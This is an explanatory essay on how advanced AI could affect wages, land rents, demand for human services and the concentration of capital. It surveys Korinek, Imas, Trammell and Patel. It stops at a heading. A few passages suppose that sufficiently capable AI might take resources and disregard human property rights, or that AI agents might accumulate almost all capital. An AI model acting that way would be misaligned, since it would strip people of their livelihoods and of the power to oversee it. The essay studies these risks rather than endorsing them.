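Korinek proves that human wages and the human population fall towards zero as machines keep improving, unless machines own nothing beyond what they need for their upkeep, AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that human consumption requires, or AI depends on some good that only human labour can help produce. The definition of AGI makes the third exception unlikely, and almost any machine can use land and energy, which makes the second unlikely too. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether machines own more than they need for their upkeep.

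*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a more recent model that leaves more room for coexistence. In this model, purely self-directed AI multiplies fastest when people have no capacity to contribute. But if the fastest-multiplying kind of AI is ever far enough from pure self-direction, the human population grows, which favours that kind of AI, and both populations expand without limit. This result assumes that people can still contribute.

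Korinek thought in 2018 that the race might already have started. He pointed to the rising pay of programmers, land prices in Silicon Valley and the falling labour share. He also treated large technology companies as forerunners of autonomous AI, because they absorb growing resources under weak shareholder control. The Darden School of Business reported his estimate that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human side almost stagnated. This evidence is thin, because an ordinary boom in one industry would produce the same signs and the companies' profits still belong to people.

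### Whether AI could lift the limits

AI might also find more resources, or make better use of those we have. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that it could lift one constraint after another, as the world seems to have avoided the limits that fossil fuels might have imposed. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy to extract them, they should not hold up growth permanently.

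The 5,000-fold margin between available sunlight and human energy use will last a long time only if energy use grows slowly. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. If all energy use grew at 3%, it would reach the full flow of sunlight in about 290 years. At 15%, it would take 61 years. Competition with people for land would begin sooner, because land under solar panels grows few crops. They conclude that further growth would require collecting sunlight away from Earth (Smith works for the space company Blue Origin).

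Better technology can also make a fixed resource less scarce without adding to it. Song shows that the rent on a fixed stock of computers can fall almost to zero if each machine does more and people want only a limited amount of what the machines produce. The rent persists if capacity still limits how much people can have.

This reply is therefore strongest when people decide how much AI to run, because they may eventually have enough. AI entities that turn every surplus into more AI would never have enough, so new resources would only delay scarcity.

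### Human ownership and the reservation

People own the land today, directly or through companies and governments. As long as they keep it, rising rents go to people, and the conflict over scarce land is between landowners and tenants rather than between people and machines. Korinek and Stiglitz want to secure this position by law, by making people's holdings of scarce resources non-transferable so that people could keep using them whatever the market price. They call this a human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI. For energy, which is used up when consumed, they propose permanent rights to a continuing supply.

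Supporters of a ban on sales favour it because they expect people to sell. AI entities may be more patient than human buyers and may earn more from a resource, so they would offer more for it. Suppose a plot yields $50,000 a year in rent, the rent grows by 4% a year and the interest rate is 10%. The plot is worth about $833,000, which would earn its former owner $83,000 a year. To keep up with rents, he has to reinvest 40% of that income each year, or about $33,000 in the first year. If he spends it all, his income stays flat, and after about 13 years he can no longer afford to rent the plot he sold.

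A careful owner loses nothing by selling, so the ban on sales protects owners and their heirs from the owners' impatience. But an owner who may only live on the plot or farm it himself could be giving up far more than he gets from it. Letting him lease the land but not sell it would keep most of the protection and give him an income that follows land prices. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a similar alternative, a regular payment to people that rises with the price of scarce resources. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) lists a subsistence income as a separate option and adds another, steering technological progress.

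A reservation built on existing holdings does not help people who own no land. Governments would first have to spread ownership, and the effect on inequality would depend on how land ownership relates to purchasing power. In Song's simulations, if the people with the most land also have the most purchasing power, dividing land equally lowers the Gini coefficient for access to housing from 0.23 to 0.12. If land holdings had exactly offset differences in purchasing power, equal division raises the coefficient from zero to 0.12.

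All of these schemes need AI to respect human property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Korinek and Stiglitz for the possibility that competition leaves people too weak to preserve their property rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet could conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might take what it wanted. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could defend their claims while the gap in intelligence is modest, for instance by threatening to switch off the computers. If the gap grows too large, they think people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

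## Demand for work valued because a person does it

Some buyers value work partly because a person does it. Fans who paid to see a famous singer, for example, would want a refund if a robot performed instead, even if it sang as well as she does. Under full automation, land keeps its value because machines cannot make more of it. The supply of people is also limited, but in most models this helps workers little because machines can do their work. If enough spending goes to work that buyers want a person to do, people could keep earning a substantial share of income even after machines can do every task.

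### From cheap goods to human services

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives the name relational sector to goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them. A columnist in The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) describes a small example, a purchase from a local carpenter who offered to re-sand the piece if it ever needed it. Imas thinks teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality matter far more than crafts. (Restrepo's supplementary work includes some of the same jobs, but there a person keeps the job only by costing less than compute.)

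His argument starts with the new demand that Ricardo missed. When automation makes goods cheaper, households do not use the money they save to buy proportionally more of everything. A family that already eats well buys little extra food when it gets richer, but it may eat out more often or pay for a tutor. Economists call such demand nonhomothetic. If the things people buy more of as they get richer are worth less without a person, spending and jobs move towards human workers.

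About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900 and less than 2% do today, although farms now produce more food. Workers moved to manufacturing and then to services, a process known as structural change.

Baumol's cost disease strengthens the effect. A haircut takes about as long as it did two generations ago, while a factory worker makes many times as many shirts. Barbers' pay has to keep up or they would leave for factory jobs, so haircuts become expensive relative to shirts. Imas sees this as an advantage in an economy run by AI, because the high prices customers pay become workers' wages. But barbers' pay rose because factories competed for workers, and a fully automated factory would not. Barbers' pay would then depend on how much customers preferred them to machines.

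Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. The ceramic cups and seats would appeal to customers just as much if robots made the coffee, so the example is weaker evidence of demand for human work than it seems.

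Imas accepts that the labour share may well shrink, and that land, energy and compute may absorb a lot of income. He claims only that labour's share will not fall to zero, because demand for the relational sector is hard to satisfy fully. He is less hopeful about developing countries, many of which rely on exporting standardised goods to rich ones.

### What people buy as they get richer

The main historical evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020). The paper uses post-war data from 39 countries to separate the effects of rising income and changing relative prices on how employment moves between agriculture, manufacturing and services. Rising income accounts for over 73% of the movement within countries that the model predicts (Imas puts the figure at over 75%). Timo Boppart's earlier work on the United States had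 found that the two causes contributed roughly equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to his grouping all goods into one sector and his assumption that demand for services becomes less sensitive to price as the economy grows.

American household data show a similar pattern. When the average household increases its total spending by 10% and prices don't change, it spends about 12% more on services, 8% more on manufactured goods and 4% more on food at home.

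These findings support the claim that richer people buy different things, but they give little evidence about whether people want a human provider. The services category of household spending includes housing, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals, so a family that moves to a bigger flat spends more on services without hiring anyone.

Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, traced the labour used to produce about 400 American goods and services through their supply chains, then matched the results to household purchases. Higher-income households spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth by itself pushes the labour share of income up. In his model, this offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. After that, the price of equipment relative to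 consumer goods fell by about 6% a year instead of 3%, and the labour share declined.

Technology therefore had a larger effect than the taste for labour-intensive goods decades before AI could do most jobs. Imas reads Hubmer's work as showing that demand can shift towards human work even while the total labour share falls, which is consistent with Imas's narrower claim. However, a labour-intensive service is not necessarily relational. Many customers may have paid for a person because no machine could do the job.

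### A thousandfold fall in prices

How far spending would shift depends on the elasticity of substitution between machine-made goods and human services, written σ. Suppose households spend equally on both, and the goods then become a thousand times cheaper relative to the services. If σ is constant,

spending on services / spending on goods = 1,000^(1 − σ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio is about 32, so human services take 97% of spending. Households buy about 32 times as many goods for each hour of service as before, but they spend far less on them because each good costs a thousandth of its earlier price. With an elasticity of 1.5, households buy so many more goods that the human share of spending falls to 3%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the human share stays at 50%.

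Comin and colleagues' estimates of the elasticity are all well below 1. They estimate 0.26 from American households and 0.57 across countries, which would put the human share at 99% and 95% respectively. The 2015 version of their paper, with 25 countries, gave about 0.7, which would put the share at 89%.

But these estimates compare broad categories in a world where most services needed a person. A patient cannot replace a nurse with cheaper clothes. Under AGI, the relevant comparison is between a human nurse and a robot nurse, and the elasticity of substitution between them could easily be above 1. Past data cannot be used to estimate this elasticity because nobody has yet had that choice.

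A human share of 3% would not mean poverty in this example, because an hour of human service buys a thousand times as many machine-made goods as before, whatever the elasticity. The danger to living standards is that robot nurses become good and cheap enough to pull down human nurses' pay, or that rents rise as fast as nurses' wages.

The formula also leaves out the effect of rising income, which is central to Imas's argument and would raise the human share. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and he reports much larger ratios for dining out, entertainment and education.

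### Experiments with exclusivity and authorship

Imas draws on René Girard to explain why this demand is hard to satisfy. Girard held that people want things partly because others want them. The desire to have what others lack depends on comparison, so it persists even when everyone gets richer.

Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this taste in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an experiment in which 274 people could bid up to $15 for a custom T-shirt. In one group anyone could bid, in another the researchers barred some people at random, and in the third only people who signalled that they wanted the T-shirt could bid. According to the article, random exclusion almost doubled the average bid. Only one T-shirt was on sale in either case, so a smaller supply does not explain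 the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that people value exclusivity, but the shirt's value had nothing to do with who made it. A numbered edition made by robots could be just as exclusive, as could a house on a private beach. Demand for exclusivity creates jobs only if human work provides it better than machines do.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this by having people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports that exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. He thinks this is because people sense that AI work can always be reproduced, whatever the stated number of copies. On Patel's podcast, however, he said the price of AI prints was the same whether there was one copy or 500. The two accounts are compatible if the 21% estimate was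 too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Either way, the human advantage is larger for unique works than for mass-produced ones, and most people cannot make a living from unique works.

Buyers also have to know whether a person made the work. Researchers at Columbia Business School ran labelling experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half generated by AI in similar styles. People generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. The researchers think human artists may be able to preserve their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI images. Buyers would have to trust the labels, and sellers of AI work would have a strong incentive to fake them. Imas expects certifying provenance to be among the new jobs.

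Buyers may also say they prefer human work without paying for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. They asked them to assess the story and say how much money they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. In an article on the experiment, *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), they suggest that human authorship may matter less to readers than readers think. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned June and July 2026 auctions of artworks and of mugs with poems on them, where they would tell some bidders that a person had made the work and others that AI had.

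Art and fiction are convenient to study, but they employ few people compared with health care and schools. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to ask, for example, what patients would pay for fully automated medical care and what they would pay if a doctor still delivered the diagnosis. If patients paid enough extra for the doctor, medicine could remain a human job even after machines took over the rest of the work.

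### New things for machines to make

Trammell's reply in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) begins by strengthening the case he goes on to reject. Even a mild taste for human services can give workers nearly all of consumers' spending if people get enough of everything else. In one version of his model, a person's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L the quantity of human services, and N the most satisfaction that existing machine-made products could ever provide. Human services can provide at most 1. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit.

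With N and K both at 10 and L at 1, human services receive 9% of spending. If machines then make ten times as many of the same products, people have so much of each that one more unit is almost worthless, and the human share rises to 99%. But if new products also raise N tenfold, the human share falls to 1%. The human share therefore depends on whether inventors keep finding new things for machines to make, and under AGI the machines would do the inventing.

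Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented goods that more horses could not replace, such as cars and smartphones.

He finds the same pattern within a single market. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Its maker could limit supply to keep the price up, and many people are attached to the brand, but competitors kept inventing other drinks.

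In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer, yet it spends almost nothing on such performers. Billionaires' purchases today therefore do not reliably predict what everyone will buy when they are that rich.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. He points to education, care, hospitality and other more relational services, which together already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This is a fair objection to the Mongolian example, which leaves out healers and teachers. But it does not show that people would still want human teachers if machines could teach well, and the 50 million includes workers whose customers may care only about the result.

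Trammell also argues that people will have better and better alternatives to spending time on human services. Many people would not watch a mediocre film even for free, because they have something better to do. As machine-made entertainment improves, people will give up more by spending an evening at a human performance, and some might refuse a free ticket. Appetite and space at home impose similar limits, since a human-cooked meal displaces another meal and a handmade chair takes up room. The argument is weaker where the machine alternative takes just as long, as with an hour of therapy.

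He concludes that people's preference for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. He grants that he could be wrong, because perhaps no invention will ever be more entertaining than football played by humans.

### Whether the money comes back

Patel objects that only people have this preference. Machines that build factories create no demand for coffee made by a human, so whatever people spend on machine-made goods leaves the human economy. He concludes that the human part of the economy must keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

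As long as people own the machines, however, the money comes back to them as profit, and they can spend it on human services. Suppose half of their consumption goes to such services, which require only labour. If people consume all their income, labour receives 50% of it, however much of the money first passes through automated factories. If they invest 90% of it in machines built by other machines, labour receives only 5%. The result is the same if AI systems receive 90% of income and buy nothing from people.

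Patel's objection is therefore strongest if AI can own property, or if much of the wealth belongs to people who never feel they have enough capital. Imas replies that a glut of capital would lower the return on investment and encourage the rich to consume more. That would help workers only if the rich do spend more when returns fall, and if some of the extra spending pays for work done by people.

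### Whether tastes will change

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, expects the preference for people to last. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that most people will prefer human sexual partners to robots, however good the robots become. People would therefore still court each other, and courtship would support its own economy, because a perfect gift that any robot can produce will not impress anyone. He also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable.

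Thompson finds it inconsistent to worry about envy in a world of abundance but dismiss the wish for human company. If people still care enough about one another to resent a richer neighbour, he argues, they will also care enough to give one another work. His argument makes continued demand for human work plausible, but competition for status can take forms that employ nobody. Trammell notes that rich people already compete by owning racehorses and media companies, or by being richer than one another.

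Professional chess is perhaps the clearest existing test of whether demand for human work lasts once machines do it better. Computers have long played far better than any person, yet people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch machines. This preference may not extend to work such as treating depression, because a chess match is a contest between people, while a patient may care mainly about recovering.

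Imas told Patel he has often heard the argument that people will come to regard an AI therapist as the better product. He was unsure, but suggested that evolution could favor people who are reluctant to replace human relationships with AI, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel pointed out that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, natural selection takes many generations, and a change in habits could put therapists out of work within a decade.

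### What the jobs would be like

Imas expects relational work to be more personal and less interchangeable than the work it replaces, at least in some cases. He rejects the worry that only gifted artists could do it, because a worker just has to make the customer feel that someone made the product for them. But he acknowledges that a tailor with loyal customers may still work for a company that keeps the profit.

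When warmth is part of the product, the employer has a reason to control it. A barista whose job includes writing friendly notes has to write them on bad days too. Shy people would be at a disadvantage that training might not remove. Clara Collier asks in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* how people would get these jobs.

Past growth in such demand has mainly helped workers at the two ends of the skill range. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* (2026) finds that as people get richer, they shift their spending toward sectors that mostly employ high-skilled and low-skilled workers. This shift explains 42% of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the rise for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other changes held low-skilled wages back. As an economy gets richer, demand may therefore grow for doctors and waiters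 but not much for workers whose skills fall between theirs.

Pay would also depend on how many people moved into this work. If 30 of every 100 workers have relational jobs and the other 70 join them after losing theirs, the number of relational workers rises to 3.3 times its original level. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between human services and machine-made goods, and no increase in the goods, each worker's pay measured in those goods falls by 91%. If machines make ten times as many goods, pay instead rises to nine times its original level. With an elasticity of 1.5 and the same tenfold increase, pay roughly doubles.

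In this model, pay rises whenever machine output grows faster than the number of people in relational jobs. Pay is therefore most likely to crash if AI displaces workers before it makes the economy much richer. The model also assumes that robots cannot offer the same service and that income is not too concentrated. If one person in a hundred owned almost everything, the other 99 would depend, directly or indirectly, on that person's spending. The owner could hire many cooks, gardeners and musicians, but would have limited time to enjoy their work.

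How widely income is spread also depends on the kind of service. A podcaster like Thompson can reach a huge audience, so a few popular hosts could collect most of what listeners spend. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers might keep the labour share from vanishing while everyone else's wages fell towards zero as a share of GDP. But a nurse or nursery teacher can look after only a few people at a time, so demand for human care would spread income among far more workers.

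## Capital ownership and inequality when wages matter little

If demand for human services is too weak to keep wages a large part of income, what people can spend will depend mainly on what they own. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership would then become increasingly concentrated unless governments redistributed it. They build on economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which they consider wrong about the past but probably right about a fully automated future.

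### Why accumulation used to limit itself

In Piketty's account, rich people's wealth grows faster than everyone else's because they save more of their income and earn higher returns. They can hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger initial endowments tended to earn higher returns. The gap between rich and poor widens from one generation to the next until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

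Piketty's best-known formula is r > g, where r is the return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy. In Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he argues that a larger gap between r and g magnifies inequalities that begin with luck, such as an unusually good career. He writes that r > g "is certainly not a problem in itself", since it holds even in common models where everyone owns the same amount of capital.

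Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes very unequal only if the asset earns a large share of total income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, yet this hardly affects inequality. Capital in rich countries has usually received between 20% and 40% of income, so inequality depends heavily on whether that share rises when the rich accumulate capital faster.

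While production needs workers, capital's share of income tends to fall as capital accumulates, because extra equipment adds little without more people to use it. Suppose capital starts with a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5. Doubling the capital raises output by 20%, but the return on each unit of capital falls by 64%. Owners' total income drops by 28%, while wages rise by 44%. Any one owner gains by saving more, but when all owners do so, the benefit goes to workers. With an elasticity of 2, the same doubling raises owners' income by 61% and wages by only 14%, so capital's share rises instead of falling.

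Trammell and Patel think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1 in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They add that the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. If capital easily replaced labour, machines could have multiplied without more workers, and each new technology could have permanently raised the growth rate.

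Piketty's evidence comes from mid-20th-century Britain and France, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income dipped. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were below 1, that share should have risen. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* explains the economist Matthew Rognlie's reply that Piketty had neglected depreciation. According to Trammell and Patel, the anomaly disappears once one corrects for depreciation and capital-goods prices and excludes housing.

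Full automation would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, because robots that need no human workers stay useful however many there are. This would happen even if some jobs remained, as long as capital was abundant and every product had a machine-made alternative that buyers considered a close substitute. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel allow that people might still work and earn very high wages, but those wages would be a small part of total income.

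### Who owns the capital now

Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient in America is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in a single fund that owned all the capital in the world, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%.

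They expect a worse outcome because the poor own the wrong kinds of capital. Shares in public companies should pay much higher dividends after automation, but in 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of them, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. That implies a Gini coefficient of 0.9 before counting inequality within each group. In 2022, 42% of families held no shares. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that the proportion holding some had risen from 53% to 58% in three years. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), but because ownership is so concentrated, that figure mostly reflects the holdings of the rich.

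A house is a poor hedge against losing one's wage to automation. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy, and very rich buyers are unlikely to want an ordinary family home near Kansas City. It doesn't come with much land, either. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price is therefore for a building that slowly wears out, or for being close to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. A home protects its owner against rising rents, but it provides no income to replace a lost wage.

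Ordinary savers may be unable to invest in some of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of proprietary technology. Outsiders find such technology hard to value, and publishing the details would make it less valuable, so large investors who can investigate a firm for themselves will pay more for it than the public would. If a few people came to own almost everything, firms would have even less reason to offer shares to everyone else.

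Trammell sounded less worried about this six months later, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026). He pointed out that public companies still make up well over 80% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that AI would make it cheaper for companies to meet disclosure rules.

### A century of different saving rates

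Trammell and Patel think the income Gini would then settle at around 0.95 if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and had no good or bad luck. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates, and when almost all income comes from capital, even a modest difference in saving has very large effects.

Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 10% a year on it. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. The other saves half, so its wealth grows by 5%. After a century the first family has $5.5 billion and the second has $132 million. The first is then 42 times as rich as the second, even though the second is about 130 times as rich as it was at the start.

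For the first 43 years, the family with more wealth has the lower standard of living. It starts by spending $10,000 a year while the other spends $50,000. By the end of the century it spends $55 million a year and the other spends $6.6 million.

Differences in returns have a similar effect. If the thrifty family earned 12% instead of 10%, its fortune after a century would be five times as large. But however high the return, a family that spends everything it earns stays at $1 million, and one that starts with nothing still has nothing.

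Today, people without capital can save part of their wages. Young workers also earn more because they use equipment that older people's savings paid for. Some people become rich by founding a company or joining one early, so not all new fortunes go to heirs. Trammell and Patel expect these routes to close when investors' AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. A child's position would then depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. If people lived much longer but passed on their wealth only at death, their children might wait most of a lifetime for it.

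### Richer but further behind

Judged by consumption alone, the family with $132 million has done very well. Ben Thompson asks in Stratechery why it should matter who owns the robots if everyone has every material thing they want. In *Dos Capital*, a round-up of responses to the essay, Zvi says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing even if other people owned galaxies. But Patel thinks such extreme inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone lived in luxury.

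Thompson also explains why people might mind. He grew up in a small Wisconsin town, and his first flight, at about ten, gave him a sense of status because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see people on private jets. He concludes, without citing research, that happiness depends more on how we compare with others than on how much we have.

Zvi cites a more reassuring meta-study in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. This is evidence against the idea that inequality by itself makes societies unhappy. It does not show that people are indifferent to their own rank, and Imas and Madarász's T-shirt experiment suggests that they like having what others cannot. No country has ever had an income Gini near 0.95, so nobody knows how people would feel in a country that unequal.

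Relative wealth can also affect what people can do, whether or not they feel envious. A family with $5.5 billion can outbid one with $132 million for a private beach. Zvi thinks the best reason to worry about inequality is that great wealth turns into political power.

### People and machines that never have enough

Most people want extra money less as they get richer, but Trammell argues that the exceptions would gradually come to own most of the wealth. Suppose that one person in a hundred saves 90% of his income and the others save half, and that they all start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it. The high savers' share of total wealth rises from 1% to 30% after a century and to 95% after two. From then on, what the economy produces depends mainly on what they want.

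People might keep accumulating capital for many reasons. Trammell mentions in Forethought that a person could want extra years of life, or could be a utilitarian who wants to create happy artificial minds. Others want to be richer than their rivals. In principle, two people competing to own more could drive capital's share of income to 100% if machines can build machines without labour. Patel sees the same tendency in Mark Zuckerberg, who could take Meta's profits as dividends and spend them but prefers the company to build more data centres.

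People's wealth depends on how they invest as well as how much they save. Suppose an investor makes repeated even-money bets and wins 60% of them. If he stakes 20% of his wealth each time, it typically grows by about 2% a bet. If he stakes half, it typically shrinks by about 3% a bet, even though he wins more often than he loses. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which here is 20%. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

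AI systems could be better at accumulating capital than any human family. Patel expects competition to favour firms and AI agents that reinvest what they earn, much as evolution favours organisms that reproduce. Zvi finds it odd that the essay discusses charitable trusts, but not AIs, as possible owners of the future. He argues that if AIs can own property, those instructed to earn the highest return will end up with all the capital. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose reply Zvi endorses, also expects the human share of capital to fall to about zero. The gap between people and AIs would then be much larger than the 42-to-1 gap between two families.

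### Countries without much capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers but little equipment, so importing machines and modern methods raised output a lot. If output everywhere is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labor, a poor country with a tenth as much capital per worker as a rich one has 46% of the rich country's income per person. A new machine earns 4.6 times as much in the poor country, which gives investors a strong reason to send machines there.

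Robots that work without people would earn about the same in the rich country as in the poor one, so this reason for the poor country to catch up would disappear. Incomes would become roughly proportional to the capital people own, and the poor country's income per person would fall from 46% of the rich country's to 10%. Trammell and Patel credit Korinek and Stiglitz with the point that this kind of catching up would end.

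Oil or minerals could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf for its energy, not its workers. But natural resources provide only a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Trammell mainly advises poor countries to buy shares in the AI economy soon, through a national investment fund or subsidies for citizens who invest. If AI raises returns to 30% a year, $1,000 grows to almost $14,000 in ten years. He also suggests investing in training in case AGI takes a long time to arrive. But poor countries have little to invest and may choose the wrong companies. Patel notes that a small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created today.

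How much AI increases inequality depends on who captures the gains. Imas contrasts electricity, which mainly benefited its users, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. He thinks that if freely available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, companies everywhere will soon have AGI, and a broad index fund will capture much of the gain. He also thinks some poor countries could leap ahead, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which is more common there than in Germany.

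### Whether capital would keep accumulating

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. People stop adding capital when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. AI hardware goes out of date so quickly that it might lose 30% of its value a year. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. Faster progress in AI makes workers easier to replace, but it also raises the return each machine must earn by making it obsolete sooner.

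This hurdle is lower than it looks, because a machine becomes obsolete when a newer one does the same work for less. If the price of the same computing power falls from $100 to $70 in a year, the income needed to justify buying it falls from $33 to $23. Accumulation stops only if the value of the work falls about as fast as the price. This has usually happened with computing, and Trammell describes Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months. But Patel says that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out.

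Trammell also argues that little would change if labour's share settled at a very low level, say below 5%, instead of reaching zero. Even Albrecht's intermediate case, in which capital receives 75% of income, would be very unequal. If capital receives about 35% of American income today, with an income Gini of 0.42, and the Gini would be 0.75 if capital received everything, linear interpolation gives about 0.62 for Albrecht's case. That is almost South Africa's record.

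### Who would pay a tax on capital

Albrecht has a stronger objection to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a high and progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and a government taxes returns at 50%, firms have to offer 10% before tax to attract any capital, so they use less of it. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would prevent owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it.

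The size of this effect depends on how much production relies on capital. With an elasticity of 1, no depreciation and capital receiving a third of income, a 50% tax eventually lowers output by 29%. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up 12% worse off, or 69% worse off if capital receives three quarters of income. This supports Albrecht's claim that the features of AI that increase inequality also make taxing capital more harmful to workers.

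The result assumes that savers will not accept less than a fixed return. Someone who accumulates wealth for its own sake might keep saving at 3%, and Trammell and Patel worry most about such people's fortunes. The result also assumes that wages depend on how much capital each worker uses. After full automation, in models where total output is the sum of what people and machines each produce, less capital no longer lowers wages.

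With a 50% tax on its capital income, the family that saves 90% would grow its wealth by 4.5% a year instead of 9%. After a century, it would be 82 times richer than at the start instead of 5,500 times. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, but they would still tax it because they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

### Fortunes that break up

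Great fortunes have rarely lasted. Imas points out that past industrialists built libraries, partly to win admiration, and that they all eventually died. Their heirs often squandered or mismanaged the money. Patel thinks the Rockefellers might be trillionaires by now if index funds had existed to let them invest in the whole economy. Trammell thinks some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, and that only the dispersal of fortunes in these ways has kept them from owning most of the economy.

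Dividing estates among children would do little by itself to reduce the concentration of wealth. A fortune that grows by 9% a year reaches 8.6 times its original size over a 25-year generation. Assuming that spouses brought no money of their own, a family would need nine children in every generation for each heir to have less than the parents did. At 5% growth, four children would be enough.

In an economy without significant wages, the descendants of a reckless heir who spent the whole family fortune could almost never recover. Trammell and Patel expect families to respond by tying up their wealth in trusts that heirs cannot quickly spend. AI trustees might follow the terms of these trusts more reliably than human ones. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way, since American law requires them to spend only about 5% of their assets a year. At a 10% return, a foundation that spent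 the minimum would double its assets about every 14 years.

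## Sharing income with people who do not work, and whether it would last

In an economy with almost no wages, a person who owns nothing can live only on income that owners of capital give up. Economists have worked out in some detail how a government could share that income. It is much less certain that governments would keep sharing it with people whose work nobody needed.

### Who should stop working first

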